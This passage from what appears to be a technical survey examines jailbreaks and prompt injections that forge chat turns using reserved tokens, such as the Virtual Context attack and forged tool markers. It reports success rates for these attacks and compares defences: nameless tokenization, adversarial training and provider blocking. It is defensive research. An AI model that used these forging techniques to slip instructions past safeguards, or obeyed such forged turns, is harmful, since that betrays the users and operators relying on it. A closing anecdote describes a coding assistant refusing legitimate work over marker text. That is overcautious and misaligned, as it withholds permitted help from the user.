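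exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity filters can catch the strings that GCG adds because those strings have very high perplexity. Zhou and colleagues report that Virtual Context prompts have a perplexity two orders of magnitude below that of the plain harmful requests, and conclude that the attack can get past some of these filters. That is plausible for Virtual Context alone, but combining it with GCG leaves GCG's high-perplexity string in the message. Repetition may also explain part of the low figure, because the affirmative prefix restates the request and repeated words are easy to predict. Low perplexity does not help the attack evade a filter that searches for the separator.

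The version published in November 2024 adds a test of three more defences, which was missing from the July preprint. With paraphrasing, a language model rewords the user's message before the target model reads it. The in-context defence puts examples of refusals before the message for the model to imitate. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly. The success rates, in per cent, were:

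| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | In-context examples | Self-Reminder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoDAN | 32.69 | 8.65 | 14.42 | 21.15 |
| PAIR | 35.57 | 18.26 | 25.00 | 24.04 |
| DeepInception | 20.19 | 10.58 | 8.65 | 12.50 |
| Virtual Context | 51.92 | 23.08 | 28.85 | 25.96 |

Each of the three defences roughly halved Virtual Context's success rate. Zhou and colleagues stress that it still did best against each one, but its lead over PAIR shrank from 16 percentage points to between 2 and 5. If they used the same 104 requests as in the main test, which fits the figures, that lead is two to five requests and could easily be due to chance.

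"Virtual Context" does not name the model attacked in its defence tests, and the undefended success rates there match none of the five models in its main test. It is also unclear whether paraphrasing worked by removing the separator or by rewording the request. Even with the table of defence results added, the paper lists the lack of "comprehensive defensive testing" among its limitations.

### Checking whether user text can produce reserved tokens

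An operator who runs an open-weight model can start by typing the model's own markers into a message and looking at the resulting token numbers. Yang, Jang and Lim (*Nameless Tokenization*, September 2026) did this for 256 chat tokenizers from among the most downloaded models on a public hub. They rendered sample conversations to find the reserved tokens each template uses. Then they put the written forms of those tokens in a user message, alone, inside a sentence, and with changes to the spacing and Unicode characters. In all 256 tokenizers, user text could produce at least one reserved token.

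In 2024, Willison suggested two possible remedies. One was the split_special_tokens option, which breaks typed markers into ordinary tokens. The other was the standard function for applying a chat template, which "should correctly handle this", though Willison wanted confirmation. Yang and colleagues found that typed markers got through that function in 99.6% of the tokenizers, and still got through in 56.6% with split_special_tokens.

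The option fails on some tokenizers because it splits only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many developers add the markers for tool calls and model reasoning to the vocabulary as ordinary tokens, so the option leaves them whole. It left 84.7% of the Qwen tokenizers and 72.2% of the DeepSeek tokenizers vulnerable, but none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

The option is more useful against Virtual Context than the 56.6% suggests, because the attack needs only the separator, not the tool or reasoning markers. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. The option missed tool or reasoning markers in 255 of them, but role markers in only four. It should therefore nearly always keep users of a plain chat system from producing the reserved separator. An agent that reads web pages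 or files through tools needs more protection, since an attacker can plant forged tool markers in those pages or files.

Operators cannot assume that their serving software stops markers in the text from becoming reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues tested six markers on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for serving models, and it converted all six to reserved tokens in both user messages and tool results.

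None of this helps where the separator is ordinary text, as in Vicuna. Mistral AI gives robustness against injected text as one reason for using reserved control tokens instead. The tokens provide that benefit only if users can't produce them.

### Encoding user text so that it cannot

Yang and colleagues propose giving reserved tokens no written form at all, which they call nameless tokenization. If E is the encoder for user text and C is the set of reserved tokens, the aim is

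E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t.

This means that nothing an attacker types can become a reserved token. The procedure has three steps:

1. Copy the tokenizer and empty the copy's table of added tokens, which it would normally check before splitting text into word fragments. Also remove the component that inserts sentence markers automatically.
2. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder for each message. Any marker now present must come from the template, so the software can safely replace it with its reserved number.
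3. Put the messages back and encode all the remaining text with the copied tokenizer, in the longest stretches possible. This keeps the split into tokens from changing where a message begins or ends.

A marker typed by a user then reaches the model as ordinary tokens, with every character intact. In tests on five models, the method produced the same tokens as standard tokenization for every prompt that contained no attack.

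Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and warn that calling the tokenizer's word-splitting component directly splits typed markers correctly but also drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji. In a few vocabularies, such as that of Kimi-K2, some reserved tokens are mixed in with the ordinary ones, so emptying the table is not enough. In those cases, their encoder finds the shortest way to spell the text without the reserved tokens.

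Simpler methods delete the markers, replace them with a placeholder or swap their characters for look-alikes. Yang and colleagues compared these methods with nameless tokenization. They gave models text to classify or answer questions about, and hid in it an instruction to print a fixed string. The attacks differed only in the kind of turn they forged around that instruction. They also gave the models 200 tasks on text that contained markers, such as copying it exactly or counting the markers.

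| Treatment of markers in user text | Forged user turn succeeds (%) | Forged system turn succeeds (%) | Forged tool result succeeds (%) | Tasks on marker text solved (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99.9 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 8.5 |
| Delete | 74.6 | 64.5 | 34.0 | 2.2 |
| Replace with placeholder | 77.8 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 23.0 |
| Swap for look-alike characters | 94.7 | 59.7 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8 | 68.0 | 7.4 | 59.9 |

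Nameless tokenization preserves the text best, which matters if users ask about chat logs or template code. But deleting the markers worked considerably better against a forged user turn. Deletion may be the better choice against that attack if a service's users rarely have a reason to type them.

All four treatments made the forged system turn more successful. Yang and colleagues explain that once the markers are ordinary text, the forged block stays inside the current user turn, where the models were more likely to follow it. The large improvement for forged tool results comes almost entirely from one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, and only two of the five models had a template with a tool role.

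### Measuring what remains

The forged user turn is the closest of these attacks to Virtual Context, because it includes a short reply that the attacker writes in the model's name before opening a new user turn for the instruction. Nameless tokenization lowered its success rate only from 99.9% to 92.8%. The same instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time without any markers and 93.0% with misspelled ones. Text that looked like a new turn therefore raised the success rate by about 30 points, and using the actual reserved tokens added only about 7 more. With a differently worded instruction, removing the reserved tokens made no real difference.

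This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models identify the speaker largely by style. Willison quotes their finding that rewording text to look less like its supposed role cut attack success from 61% to 10%.

The reserved tokens mattered much more once Yang and colleagues added a system message telling the model to treat the user's text as data and ignore any instructions in it. On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, this message stopped nearly all plain injections from working, but a forged turn with reserved tokens still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. Nameless tokenization cut those rates to 50.0% and 23.3%, but made little difference on the other three models. On Gemma-4-31B, the message alone had already reduced the forged turn's success rate to 8.1%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attack succeeded almost every time under every treatment.

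Zhan and colleagues found a large effect without any such message. They placed a forged system turn inside the result of a tool call and counted an attack as successful if the model called a tool the attacker had named. They kept the text the same and changed only how its markers were encoded. Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens adds length, so the comparison version kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words to reach the same length. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens cut the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. On Qwen3-8B, it made a difference of 8 points when the injected instruction was to call a harmful tool, and almost none when it was to steal data.

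Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation.

| Where the injected instruction appeared | Success with reserved tokens (%) | Success with ordinary tokens (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| User message, no warning (Yang and colleagues) | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| User message, with a warning to treat it as data (Yang and colleagues) | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Tool result, harmful tool call (Zhan and colleagues) | 98.2 | 39.7 |

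This is probably because a model normally takes instructions from user messages, so an instruction injected there needs little support from reserved markers. A model has less reason to follow an instruction in a tool result or a message labelled as data, so making it look like a genuine new turn can determine whether the model obeys. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to give weight to reserved markers during instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, because the markers then appear only at real turn boundaries. In all three pairs of models they compared, the instruction-tuned version gave reserved markers more weight than the base version.

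Qwen3-8B seems to be an exception because it reasons before it acts and can recognise the forged turn from its text. With reasoning switched off, the reserved tokens' effect on harmful tool calls grew from 8 points to 50.

Attackers can also get around defences that filter or re-encode markers. Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker who adapted to their defence regained most of the success it had removed.

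Both studies measured whether a model follows an instruction planted in its input, and neither tested jailbreaks. The warning to treat user text as data is also of little use against Virtual Context in a general chat service, where the user's message is the request the model has to answer.

Operators therefore need to run their own comparison on harmful requests, with the forged separator encoded first as reserved tokens and then as ordinary ones. They should also send each request without the attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) defines a suitable measure for prefilling:

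P(comply | x, prefix) − P(comply | x)

Here x is the harmful request. Subtracting the second term removes the cases where the model would have complied anyway. The same subtraction works for a forged turn.

### Training the model to refuse anyway

A forged turn can work just by looking like a real one, so the model also has to resist it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on Vicuna-7B, the most vulnerable open-weight model in their study. They added examples of their own template attacks to the training data, used 60% of the enlarged set for training and kept 40% for evaluation. Planting a short agreement at the start of the reply succeeded 98.5% of the time before this training, 26.3% after five passes through the training data and 1.9% after 20.

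Adversarial training lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues consider this a significant loss, but the less effective defences they tried lowered the score by similar amounts. Self-Reminder lowered it to 6.07 and still let the same attack succeed 78.8% of the time. SafeDecoding, which makes unsafe words less likely as the model writes, lowered it to 5.93, and the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time. The good result for adversarial training is limited because the evaluation used the same kinds of attack as the training.

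*INSEP* (2026) tries to avoid such dependence on particular attacks by training refusals against 86 different agreeing openings, ranging from formal phrases to headings and lists. It draws one at random for each harmful request at every training step, and tests with openings the model has not seen in training.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method also helps against prefilling, which its main tests did not involve. With 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing answer prefilled, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate stayed at or below 5.5% on three of the models, so it must have remained well above the average on others. The researchers conclude that some models may still need training specifically against prefilling.

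*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to plan an answer and check whether it is safe before replying. Adding prefilled text to plain harmful requests and to three types of jailbreak lowered the model's safety score by only 3.68% on average.

Most of these tests put the agreement at the true start of the reply, so good results may not carry over to forged turns. *J-Anchor* (2026), another defence against prefilling, uses the marker that opens the assistant's turn as a reference point. In a prefill attack, that marker comes before the planted agreement, but in Virtual Context the real marker comes after it. A developer who wants protection from both attacks should include forged turns in the training and test data.

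Another line of work trains models to keep instructions and data apart. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of one model. In the version without such training, a forged user turn succeeded 61.1% of the time. Giving each token an extra signal that marks the kind of text it belongs to reduced this to 26.0%. Adding nameless tokenization reduced it further to 2.0%, but raised the success of a forged system turn from 20.6% to 63.2%. ASIDE, which represents instructions and data differently inside the model, stopped both attacks, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 86.1% to 74.7%. These methods suit systems that read documents for a user, but they offer less protection against a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user and the harmful request arrives as a legitimate instruction.

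### What providers do

Some providers now block prefilling, though this does not stop Virtual Context. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling as a "powerful technique" for controlling Claude's answers, but Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not support it, according to a changelog from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The change has since reached Anthropic's smaller models. Prefilling can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic advises developers to put their instructions in the system prompt instead.

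A provider can also reject messages that contain special tokens, as *Reasoned Safety Alignment* recommends. There is some evidence that OpenAI has done so. In *Failed to generate output due to special tokens in the input*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a programmer reports that the interface suddenly began to refuse such input. The programmer could not control what the input contained, and the error message did not show which text had caused the refusal.

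Rejection can also block legitimate work. In *Disallowed special token found*, a user of Sourcegraph's coding assistant could not get help with a project about language models because its files contained the markers. Someone replied that the block was deliberate, to guard against prompt injection. Another participant suggested escaping the markers instead, as web pages do with characters that would otherwise be treated as code.
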